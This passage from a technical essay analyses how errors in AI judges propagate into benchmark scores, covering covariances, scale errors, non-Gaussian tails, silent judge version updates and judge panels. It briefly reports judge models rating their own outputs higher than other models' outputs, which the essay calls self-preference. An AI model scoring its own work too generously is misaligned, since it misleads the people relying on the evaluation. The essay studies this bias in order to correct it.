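A tester never knows s and f exactly. If the estimates are off by δs and δf, the tester's prediction for the reported rate on benchmark i is off by

(1 − p_i)δf + p_i δs

To get the covariance between benchmarks i and j, we multiply this by the same expression for j and average over the possible errors. If δs and δf are independent with mean zero, the cross terms vanish and

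Cov(q_i, q_j) = (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) var(f) + p_i p_j var(s)

So one judge acts like two graders with independent offsets, and a benchmark has a loading of 1 − p on the first and p on the second. Setting i = j in the formula gives the variance of a single score. Lee and colleagues' variance for a corrected score has the same two terms, divided by J² because the correction stretches the scale.

Human labels for about 40 harmful and 200 safe answers would give standard uncertainties of roughly 5 points for s and 1 point for f in our example. Real checks can be this small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar, and estimated the judge's true-positive rate at 87.1% from 70 pairs and its false-positive rate at 3.2% from 94. Sampling error alone gives those estimates standard uncertainties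 of about 4.0 and 1.8 points.

With uncertainties of 5 points and 1 point, and leaving out each benchmark's independent error, the formula gives:

| True harm rates of the two benchmarks | Covariance (points squared) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 2% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% and 50% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.5% and 95% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 50% and 95% | 11.9 | 0.98 |

When both rates are near zero, the covariance is close to var(f) for every pair. This is the additive model, with a loading of 1 everywhere and σ_c equal to the uncertainty of f. It is a good approximation for a suite of safety benchmarks on which current models almost never fail. When both rates are near 100%, the covariance is also nearly constant, but close to var(s). When one rate is near zero and the other is near 100%, the two benchmarks have almost independent errors, even though the same judge graded both.

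The suite average has loadings of 1 − p̄ and p̄, where p̄ is the average true rate. If half of the benchmarks have a true rate of 0.5% and half have a true rate of 50%, the judge adds 1.47 points of uncertainty to the average, and adding more benchmarks in the same proportions doesn't reduce it. A tester who had studied the judge only on the safe half, where the rate is 0.5%, would have expected 1 point.

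Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, analyse a method that estimates a model's failure rate from a few human labels and many judge labels, using assumed values of s and f. Equal small mistakes in s and f produce biases in the ratio p to 1 − p. If 2% of answers are failures (p = 0.02), a one-point mistake in f therefore biases the estimate 49 times as much as a one-point mistake in s. They conclude that f is the more important rate for testers to get right, because modern models rarely fail.

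Treating the errors in s and f as independent is reasonable when they come only from sampling, since the tester estimates s from harmful answers and f from safe ones. It is doubtful when the tester has no labels and is guessing how cautious the judge is, because a judge that flags answers more readily will usually flag more harmful answers and more safe ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which judges had to recognise correct answers to exam questions. On one model's engineering answers, Mistral Large accepted 65% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, while Gemma 4 31B accepted 51% and 8.5%. If the errors in s and f had a correlation of 0.5, the covariance would gain a term [p_i(1 − p_j) + p_j(1 − p_i)] cov(s, f), and the correlation in the second row of the table would rise from 0.22 to 0.65.

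### When the line bends

If s and f are constant, the reported rate is a linear function of the true rate, with intercept f and slope J. This distorts scores but keeps models in the right order if J is positive. The relationship becomes non-linear if s or f changes between benchmarks or models.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this with 15 language models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered the problems and also judged answers without seeing the correct solution. A problem's difficulty was its average success rate across all 15 models, with 64 attempts per model.

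The judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty, but it fell substantially when stronger models wrote the answers. This fits the earlier finding that judges accept failed code patches more often when capable agents wrote them.

The effect of difficulty is enough to bend the line. Suppose that a judge always accepts 20% of wrong answers, but accepts 60% of correct answers on a hard benchmark, 75% on a medium one and 90% on an easy one:

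| Benchmark | True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 28% |
| Medium | 50% | 47.5% |
| Easy | 80% | 76% |

The true scores are 30 points apart, but the reported gaps are 19.5 and 28.5 points, so no single pair of values for s and f would produce all three reported scores. A tester who estimated s on the easy benchmark and applied it to the hard one would expect a reported rate of 34%, not 28%.

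Fiedler measured how much the two rates vary in practice. The judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The final answer letter was missing, and the judges had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. These are the results for Mistral Large, which had the same instructions throughout:

| Subject | Correct Gemma answers accepted | Wrong Gemma answers accepted | Correct Qwen answers accepted | Wrong Qwen answers accepted |
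|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 49.1% | 94.7% | 43.1% |
| Biology | 74.6% | 65.2% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Law | 86.2% | 72.1% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Engineering | 70.5% | 36.3% | 65.0% | 20.4% |

The share of Qwen's wrong answers that the judge, Mistral Large, accepted differs by 45 points between law and engineering. A judge with constant error rates could only shrink the gap between two models, but in biology Mistral Large reversed their order. It put Qwen 12.7 points ahead of Gemma, although Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made a similar mistake.

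Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct biology answers, compared with 1% to 3% of Qwen's. Because the judges agree so closely, the cause may be how Gemma wrote its answers. The experiment also makes the judges look worse than they would on many benchmarks, because they had no reference answer and were counted as wrong when they rejected a correct answer for its faulty reasoning.

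The ends of a rating scale can also cut off a judge's offset. Suppose a judge adds one point to every answer's score on a scale from 1 to 10, but can't go above 10. A model whose answers deserve between 5 and 8 gains the full point. If half of another model's answers deserve 9 and half deserve 10, only the 9s can rise, so its average rises by 0.5. The better model's lead shrinks by half a point, although the judge applies the same rule to both.

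### Scale errors

Some grading errors multiply a score instead of adding to it. Suppose each task in a benchmark has a list of criteria, and the score is the percentage of them that the answer meets. A judge that never credits an unmet criterion but overlooks 5% of the met ones reports 95% of the true score. This is the yes-or-no formula with f = 0 and s = 0.95. An answer that deserves 80 loses 4 points, and one that deserves 20 loses 1.

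If the tester knows the scale factor only to within a relative standard uncertainty u, two scores y₁ and y₂ have a covariance of u²y₁y₂. An unknown scale factor cancels when one score is divided by another, but it does not cancel in a difference. D'Agostini gives the variance of the difference as

Var(y₁ − y₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² + u²(y₁ − y₂)²

The last term vanishes only if the scores are equal. Suppose independent errors give the difference between two ten-benchmark suite averages an uncertainty of 0.89 points, and u is 5%. For averages of 80 and 78, the scale error hardly matters, raising the uncertainty only to 0.90 points. For averages of 80 and 60, it raises the uncertainty to 1.34 points. A common scale error can change the size of the gap between two models but not their order, as long as the factor is positive.

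For yes-or-no verdicts in general, the corresponding error in the difference between two models is (p_i − p_j)(δs − δf). With the uncertainties of 5 points and 1 point used above, this contributes 2.5 points of error when the models' harm rates are 50% and 0.5%, but less than 0.1 points when they are 2% and 0.5%.

Whether an error is a pure scale error depends on what the benchmark counts. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags a safe one. Harm rates of 10% and 5% become 9% and 4.5%, so their ratio stays at 2. But if the publisher reports the share of safe answers, 90% and 95% become 91% and 95.5%. This error combines an offset with a scale error, so the ratio of the two safety scores changes slightly.

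### Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle

Combining several scores that share a scale error can give a best estimate lower than any of them. D'Agostini considers two measurements of the same quantity, 8.0 and 8.5, each with an independent error of 2% and both with a shared scale error of 10%. The standard method is to build the covariance matrix from the two readings and find the constant that fits them best, which gives 7.87 ± 0.81.

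Nuclear physicists call this Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle, after R. W. Peelle, who noticed it independently. The covariance matrix shows what goes wrong:

| | Reading of 8.0 | Reading of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of 8.0 | 0.6656 | 0.6800 |
| Reading of 8.5 | 0.6800 | 0.7514 |

The covariance, 0.68, is larger than the variance of the first reading, so the best-fit weights are 1.25 for the reading of 8.0 and −0.25 for the reading of 8.5. The combined estimate is 1.25 × 8.0 − 0.25 × 8.5, or about 7.87.

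The scale errors in the matrix are the wrong size. Both readings refer to the same true value, so a scale error of 10% should shift them by the same amount. The matrix instead uses 10% of each reading, which gives shifts of 0.80 and 0.85. The fit then attributes part of the gap between the readings to a scale factor that is too large, and lowers the estimate to compensate.

The bias grows with the number of readings. D'Agostini shows that if n readings are consistent with one another, the fit multiplies their mean by about 1/(1 + (n − 1)u²). With u = 10%, the fit loses about 8% of the mean for 10 readings and half of it for 101. In one case from particle physics, adding data points with higher values moved the fitted curve down.

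The puzzle doesn't affect an ordinary suite average, because the publisher fixes the weights in advance rather than deriving them from a covariance matrix. It can affect a suite only if someone fits a common value to the scores using covariances built from the observed scores. A researcher might do this to estimate one underlying "ability" from several benchmarks, or one attack success rate from several test sets.

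The fitted common value can be absurdly low. Suppose the scores are 60, 64 and 70, each with an independent error of 2 points, and the judge's scale factor is uncertain by 10%. The mean is 64.7, but the fitted common value is 57.4, which is lower than all three scores. With a shared offset instead of a scale error, the same procedure would give the ordinary mean.

Abe, Aliaga-Soplin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutrino-Nuclei Interaction Models*, list three conditions under which the puzzle may appear: strong correlations between the measurements, a model with too little freedom, and a conflict between the model and the data. Fitting one value to benchmarks that test different abilities can easily meet all three. Abe and colleagues recommend treating a high chi-square, the usual measure of how badly a fit misses the data, as a warning sign. In D'Agostini's example it is about 4.4,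 and a value that high would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. However, a fit with no sign of the puzzle may still describe the data poorly.

The simplest remedy is to leave the common scale error out of the fit and add it at the end. The weighted mean of 8.0 and 8.5 is 8.23, with an independent uncertainty of 0.12. Adding the common error, 10% of 8.23, in quadrature gives 8.23 ± 0.83.

Another remedy is to fit the scale factor as an unknown, with a penalty for moving it away from 1. This works only if the factor multiplies the fitted value, or if the readings' independent errors are rescaled along with the readings. A third remedy is to calculate all the scale errors from the fitted value instead of the separate readings. Ball, Del Debbio and colleagues (2009), in *Fitting Parton Distribution Data with Multiplicative Normalization Uncertainties*, found that both methods work for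 a single common scale factor but fail when several groups of data each have their own, as they would in a suite with several judges.

They illustrate the failure with two measurements, 0.9 and 1.1, that have separate scale errors of equal size and negligible other errors. The answer should be 1.00, but the penalty method gives 0.98 and the method based on the fitted value gives 1.01. Ball and colleagues solve the problem by choosing a reference value before the fit, using it for all the scale errors, and holding it fixed while they find the best estimate. They then repeat the fit with that estimate as the new reference until the two agree, which happens quickly.

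### Do judges compress the scale?

A judge compresses the scale if it gives weak answers too much credit and strong answers too little, so its scores are too close together. The yes-or-no formula produces this pattern whenever J is below 1 and the rates stay constant. For ratings on a longer scale, the best evidence comes from Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges.

Sunkavalli sorted the Portuguese essays into five groups by their human scores. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the humans had and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, on a scale of 1,000. Taken at face value, the judges' scores made the gap between the strongest and weakest fifths 278 points too small.

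However, even a perfect judge could appear to compress the scale in this test because of regression to the mean, since the human scores contain errors too. Suppose a human mistakenly gives 400 points to an essay worth 500. The essay is then more likely to end up in the weakest group, and a judge that correctly awards 500 will look 100 points too generous. The strongest group will contain more than its share of essays that humans scored too high, which make an accurate judge look too harsh.

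The English essays, with two independent human marks each, offered a way around the problem. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had no influence on the grouping. If the judges still became harsher as quality increased, regression to the mean could not be the reason. The results differed between the four sets:

| Essay set | Trend in the judges' error as quality rises | Median slope | Score range |
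|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harsher, for all 11 judges | −0.72 | 5 |
| 2 | No compression | – | – |
| 7 | Harsher, for all 11 judges | −3.28 | 12 |
| 8 | More generous | +2.04 | 25 |

Sunkavalli also calculated the same kind of slope for the two human raters, and on sets 1 and 7 its sign was opposite to that of the judges' slope. The compression on these sets is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of the method. But set 2 had no compression, and on set 8, which has long narrative essays, the judges exaggerated the differences in quality. The Portuguese essays had no second rater, so the +62 and −216 are best read as upper limits on the compression there.

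Where compression occurs, an offset measured on weak models will be wrong for stronger ones. If a judge gives weak models two points too many and strong models two points too few, subtracting two points from every score fixes the first error and doubles the second. A straight-line correction can fix both. But in an exploratory test with 100 human-scored Portuguese essays, it reduced the judges' typical error on other essays to 154 points, only slightly better than the 160 achieved with a single offset. Sunkavalli could not statistically distinguish the two methods.

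## Errors that do not follow a Gaussian distribution

The uncertainty of 3.07 points for a ten-benchmark average holds whatever the shape of the offset's distribution, as long as its variance is finite. The 26% chance of a wrong pass and the acceptance limit of 95.0 hold only if the tester's belief about the offset follows a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian can give badly wrong probabilities for the many graders that err mostly in one direction, make a few very large mistakes, or change abruptly when a provider updates the model.

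### What the variance leaves open

D'Agostini points out that the rule for the variance of a sum gives no information about the shape of the sum's distribution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a provider has changed a hidden setting of its judge, and that this change adds 10 points to every score. Without the change, the judge has no offset. The mean offset is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point and the variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, so σ_c is 3 points, as in the earlier examples.

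An offset of 8 points is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would give an offset at least that large a probability of about 1%, but the true probability is 10%.

The Gaussian doesn't always understate the risk, though. Take ten benchmarks, a threshold of 90 and a flat prior:

| Suite average | True chance of a wrong pass | Chance according to the Gaussian |
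|---|---|---|
| 92 | 10% | 37% |
| 98 | 10% | 1% |

The true chance is the same in both rows because a 10-point offset would put either model below 90. A tester who relied on the Gaussian would overestimate this chance for the model that scored 92 and underestimate it for the one that scored 98.

Assuming a Gaussian distribution distorts intervals less than tail probabilities. The Gaussian 95% interval, 6 points either side of the corrected average, would contain the true value 90% of the time. But it would miss the true value whenever the judge had an offset, and would be far too wide the rest of the time.

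Some bounds hold for distributions of every shape, but they are weak. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). For k = 3 that is 10%, and the example reaches this bound exactly, since an offset of 10 is three standard deviations above the mean of 1. A safety team that knew only the standard uncertainty of 3.07 points would have to set its acceptance limit at 103.4, which no model could reach, to keep the chance of a wrong pass at or below 5% for every shape. Assuming a Gaussian distribution lowers that limit to 95.0.

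### Why more benchmarks don't produce a bell curve

The usual justification for assuming Gaussian errors is the central limit theorem. In D'Agostini's version, a sum of independent errors is approximately Gaussian if its variance is much larger than the variance contributed by any single non-Gaussian error. The sum of just three errors with flat distributions is already close to Gaussian within two standard deviations of the mean.

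The average of a suite with one judge doesn't meet the condition. With the usual figures, the offset contributes 9 of the 9.4 units of variance for ten benchmarks and 9 of the 9.04 for a hundred, so it dominates more as benchmarks are added. In the hidden setting example, the error of the average is close to either 0 or 10 points, and the spread around each value is 0.63 points with ten benchmarks and 0.2 with a hundred. A larger suite therefore separates the two groups of errors more sharply.

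If each of the hundred benchmarks had its own judge, with an independent 10% chance of a changed setting, the central limit theorem would work well. The average offset would approximately follow a bell curve centered on 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. D'Agostini warns that the theorem can fail when systematic errors affect a whole set of measurements, and that real tails need not be Gaussian.

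The central limit theorem helps with errors that are specific to single answers, even when those errors are far from Gaussian. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer review, found that a DeepSeek model's ratings clustered at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, while human reviewers mostly gave scores from 3 to 6. If a paper deserves a 5 and a reviewer gives it a 2 or an 8 with equal chance, the error is always 3 points, up or down. If the errors were independent, the mean error over 100 such papers would be nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

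### Long tails and one-sided errors

The size of individual grading errors can also be far from Gaussian. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges mark 224 students' answers to 14 high-school exam problems, using the reference solution and its marking scheme. The judges also marked 224 AI-written solutions to the same problems. Experts had already marked all the answers and solutions. When a second expert re-marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the new marks matched the original marks and none differed by two points or more.

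The judges did much worse. The table shows how often two of them were wrong by at least a given number of points, next to a Gaussian centred on zero with the same mean squared error and rounded to whole points:

| | 1 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, students' answers | 62.3% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Gaussian | 77% | 38% | 14% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
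| Qwen 3.5 Plus, AI-written answers | 42.2% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Gaussian | 67% | 19% | 3.1% | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Both judges gave exactly the right mark more often than the Gaussian predicts, and also made more large errors. Qwen's errors on AI-written answers were smaller overall, but their tail was much heavier relative to the Gaussian. AI-written answers are the more relevant case for AI benchmarks, but the evidence for this heavy tail comes from only a few of them. Qwen's mark was off by at least 5 points on three answers, and by at least 10 on one of those. That one answer accounts for about a third of Qwen's mean squared error.

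The largest errors seem to be mostly generous. Mao and colleagues examined 64 students' answers on which Gemini was wrong by two points or more. In 26 the dispute was over how severely to penalise a mistake, often because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from it. In another 20 Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and the remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Mao and colleagues describe four cases in detail, and Gemini gave too many marks in all of them:

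| Problem | Expert's mark out of 14 | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | 2 | 11 |
| Sequence | 1 | 7 |
| Triangle | 9 | 14 |
| Sequence | 5 | 10 |

In the trigonometry case, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini identified the mistake but still gave credit for the later steps because they looked sound. These cases are good evidence that judges over-score plausible but flawed mathematics. They don't establish how one-sided the errors are overall, because the published error rates don't distinguish over-scoring from under-scoring.

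*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that operate computers, reports three times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections across all judges, and about twice as many for the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as finished, which accounted for two thirds of all errors.

Other graders tend to be too harsh. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared human and AI marks on several sets of texts. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human marks were at the top two levels, but none of the three language-model judges put more than 4.2% of its marks there. The judges may have lacked marking conventions that the human raters knew. Program graders can be harsh too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software,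 reports 28 defects in its own checking programs. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted faulty work.

If a tester knows which way a grader leans, a bell curve centred on zero is a poor model of the offset, because it puts half of its probability in the unlikely direction. Suppose the evidence suggests that a judge is between 0 and 6 points too generous. A uniform distribution over that range has a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1.7. The tester should subtract the 3 points from the published score. Under this distribution, the true score cannot be higher than the published one, apart from independent error.

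### Benchmarks that rarely fail together

A covariance matrix contains one number for each pair of benchmarks, which is an average over everything that might happen. It can't distinguish a judge that is often a little wrong everywhere from one that is almost always right and occasionally very wrong everywhere. The table compares three kinds of shared offset for ten benchmarks, after the tester has subtracted the mean offset:

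| Shared offset | Covariance | Average more than 2 points too high | More than 8 points | More than 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ_c = 3 | 9 | 26% | 0.5% | Practically never |
| 10 points with a 10% chance | 9 | 10% | 9% | Practically never |
| 30 points with a 1% chance | 8.9 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The covariance matrices are almost identical, but someone choosing between these judges for a safety test would care a great deal about the last column.

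Errors with zero covariance can still be dependent unless they are jointly Gaussian. Suppose a fault corrupts 2% of grading runs and makes every score in the run 10 points too high or too low, with an independent coin toss for each benchmark. The covariance is zero because the signs are independent, but any two benchmarks are wrong together in 2% of runs, compared with 0.04% if the fault struck each benchmark independently at the same rate. The average changes little because the errors tend to cancel, but the fault can still change the result under a policy that requires a pass on every benchmark.

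Real graders have weaknesses that could cause such joint failures. For example, the *SARSteer* judge's false alarms were all refusals followed by harmless information. Most models may write few such answers, so a tester would see only a small offset. But if a developer trained a model to refuse in this style, the judge could underrate that model on every safety benchmark at once.

Grading programs can also fail on groups of tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The audit found problems in 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark. In 57% of these, the checking program didn't match the instructions. One checker required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Another 29% had problems with resources such as memory or disk space, so a correct solution could fail.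 Moving the benchmark to a platform with tighter limits could make several of these tasks fail together for every model.

Past scores are a poor guide to rare events of this kind. If a judge has a 1% chance of failing on any given model, it has a 61% chance of not failing on any of the first fifty. A covariance estimated from those fifty models would probably not reflect this risk.

### Changes of judge version

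Provider updates are a more frequent cause of sudden shared errors. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, the 12 judges included five pairs in which one model was the successor of the other. The table gives the change in average score on the same 977 Portuguese essays, and a 90% interval for the change in kappa, the measure of agreement with the human scores:

| Change of version | Shift, points of 1,000 | Change in kappa |
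|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance, and their root mean square was 90 points. Two judges picked at random from the panel would typically differ by about the same amount, because the standard deviation between judges was 64 points and 64 × √2 is about 90. On this small sample, upgrading a judge changed its severity about as much as replacing it with an unrelated one. The direction of the change was also unpredictable, since one Sonnet update made the judge more generous and the next made it much harsher.

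Jumps like these make scores from before and after a grader update incomparable, whether in a school's records or on a leaderboard. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two cohorts of equal ability would see scores fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores.

A Gaussian distribution poorly describes an error that is usually constant but occasionally jumps. If a judge's offset jumps by 9 points on a 100-point scale once a year and otherwise stays constant, its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A Gaussian with that standard deviation would produce a monthly change of at least 9 points about once in 150 years.

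Jumps are easy to detect. Sunkavalli tested a monitor that has the old and new versions of a grader score the same 20 essays and applies a paired t-test to the differences. The monitor needs no human marks, and it works even after the provider has withdrawn the old version, if the tester has kept the old scores. The differences for single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the mean of 20 has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points. The monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

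Watching for a change in kappa also works, but less well. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift, and it would not have shown whether the new version was harsher or more generous.

A new version of a judge can do more than shift the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined a change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 as a reviewer of proposals. The new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the scores no longer distinguish most of the proposals. The study suggests a check of about 200 calls before deployment, which can tell this failure from a simple shift or a change in the ranking.

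A provider may also change a hosted judge without announcing it, so the tester doesn't know when to run a comparison. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of anchor answers, whose human labels never change, into the judge's normal work. A change in the system under test can affect the scores of its new answers but not those of the anchors, so if the anchors' scores move, the judge must have changed.

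A publisher can avoid the problem for a while by keeping one version of the judge for the life of a benchmark. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a method for building benchmarks of AI agents, does this after finding that a grader from a different model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Such a change would require resetting any pass mark. But a publisher can keep using a hosted judge only as long as the provider offers it, and one of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study.

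### Monte Carlo propagation

Metrologists handle errors that are not Gaussian with a standard method that JCGM published in 2008 as a supplement to its uncertainty guide. The method propagates whole distributions by Monte Carlo, or repeated random simulation. The tester chooses a distribution of any shape for each source of error, then many times over draws one random value from each and calculates the result. The results form a distribution from which the tester can read the mean, the standard deviation, an interval or the chance of crossing a threshold. Van der Veen and colleagues follow the supplement's guidance of at least 10,000/(1 − p) repetitions for an interval with probability p, or 200,000 for a 95% interval.

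One of their examples has the same structure as a suite with a common judge. A molecule of phenol contains six carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The atomic mass of carbon is uncertain within a range, and they treat every value in it as equally likely. The same value applies to all six carbon atoms, so its error enters the total six times and dominates the uncertainty. The distribution of the molecule's mass is therefore almost flat, with steep edges. The half-width of the 95% interval is 1.67 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a Gaussian, so the usual formula would make the interval too wide.

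For a benchmark suite, a simulation can combine ordinary uncertainty with the risk of a sudden change. Suppose that a tester calibrated a judge last month, which left a Gaussian uncertainty of 1 point in its offset, and believes there is a 15% chance that the provider has updated it since. For the size of the jump, the tester draws one of the five shifts in Sunkavalli's audit, divided by ten to fit a 100-point scale. With ten benchmarks and a threshold of 90, the results are:

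| Suite average | Chance of a wrong pass, simulated distribution | Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 99 | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the remaining 3% comes from a possible 12.5-point jump towards leniency. A higher score does little to reduce that risk, but a monitor that re-grades old answers can reduce it. If re-grading 20 answers raises no alarm, and the monitor is as sensitive as it was in the essay audit, the chance of a wrong pass at 99 falls to about 0.5%.

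The tester still has to supply the 15%, perhaps from the provider's record of past updates, and assume that shifts in essay marking are a fair guide to shifts on the benchmarks. More repetitions would make the 3.0% more precise under those assumptions without making the assumptions more accurate.

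## Panels of several judges

A panel makes a score less dependent on any one judge. If a provider's update makes one of three judges score 12.5 points higher, the average of the three rises by only 4.2 points. Many publishers therefore combine judges from different companies and hope that their errors will largely cancel. The errors cancel less the more often the judges are wrong in the same direction.

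### The variance of a panel

Suppose that n judges each grade the same suite and that the tester is equally uncertain about the offset of each, with variance v. If any two offsets have correlation r, their covariance is rv, and the same sum as for benchmarks gives

Var(panel) = v × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0.6 and five judges, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68. The standard deviation is then √0.68, or 82%, of a single judge's, a reduction of only 18%. Even an unlimited number of judges would reduce it by just 23%. For judges whose offsets each have a standard uncertainty of 3 points, the panel's uncertainty in points is:

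| Correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.19 | 1.99 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 0.6 | 2.57 | 2.47 | 2.41 | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.85 |

In the earlier example of a ten-benchmark suite, five judges with r = 0.6 would reduce the uncertainty of the average from 3.07 to 2.55 points. For a model that scores 92 against a threshold of 90, the chance of a wrong pass would fall from 26% to 22%.

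The formula applies to an average of scores. If the judges give yes-or-no verdicts, the panel can instead take a majority vote on each answer, which can work much better when the judges make mistakes on different answers. Suppose five judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe answers as harmful. Averaging their reported rates leaves an error of 5 points on a set of safe answers, no matter which ones they flag. But if their mistakes are independent, three or more judges will flag the same safe answer only about 0.1% of the time, so a vote almost eliminates the offset they share. If they all flag the same answers, the vote leaves the error at 5 points.

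### Errors that a panel reduces

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured how much panels reduce offsets in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, using three prompts and four rating scales. The reference was the average rating of 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Combining three different models with the same prompt and scale reduced the average size of the offset by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could differ as well, the reductions were 37% and 35%. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

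If the offsets are roughly Gaussian around zero, the panel formula gives rough values of r from these reductions. When the judges share a prompt and scale, r is about 0.3 for sentiment and 0.5 for toxicity, but it is only about 0.1 for both when prompts and scales vary. A publisher that sends one prompt to every judge may be losing much of the benefit of a panel. However, some of the improvement for toxicity comes from diluting the effect of one scale, from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated sentences as too toxic. The offsets were also small to begin with, averaging 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7.

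A panel also limits the effect of an unusually strict or lenient judge. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the assertions it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. The benchmark uses a majority vote, so neither Gemini nor Claude can decide a verdict alone.

A panel also dilutes self-preference. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) averages three judges because models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. If only one of the three has this bias towards a given model, averaging reduces the effect to about 1.1%. Developers with no judge on the panel do not get this remaining boost.

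Averaging over several judges may not reduce one judge's bias enough when the leading models are close together. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, used three judges, two of which were also contestants. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated itself 0.83 points too high relative to the other judges, after adjusting for its general strictness and the quality of its work. This was about twice the gap between the top two models. Averaging over three judges reduces the excess to 0.28 points, still about two thirds of that gap, and *K-Bench* attributes the order at the top of its pooled ranking to this one judge. It recommends relying on the judge that was not a contestant where that judge's ranking differs from the pooled one. Excluding each judge's ratings of its own work would be a simpler precaution than adding more judges.

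### Agreement on wrong answers

The best-known evidence that language models make the same mistakes comes from Kim and colleagues. On the four-option questions in HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

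More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared providers. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because where the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Still, a publisher that replaces weak judges with strong ones can't assume that the new judges' errors will be independent.

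The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. It doesn't depend on how many such questions there are, so it is not an estimate of r. Suppose that two judges each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about four questions, and the correlation between one judge being wrong and the other being wrong is zero, even if they choose the same wrong option on all four. If they are wrong on the same 20 questions, that correlation is 1, even if they never choose the same option. With yes-or-no verdicts, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the measure would be 100% for any pair.

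Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and calculated the correlation between the models' differences from human ratings. It was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This correlation is closer to r, but it describes errors on individual résumés rather than in an average score. Any mistake in the human rating raises the correlation because it affects both models' differences, while a constant leniency does not change the correlation.

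### Votes that are not independent

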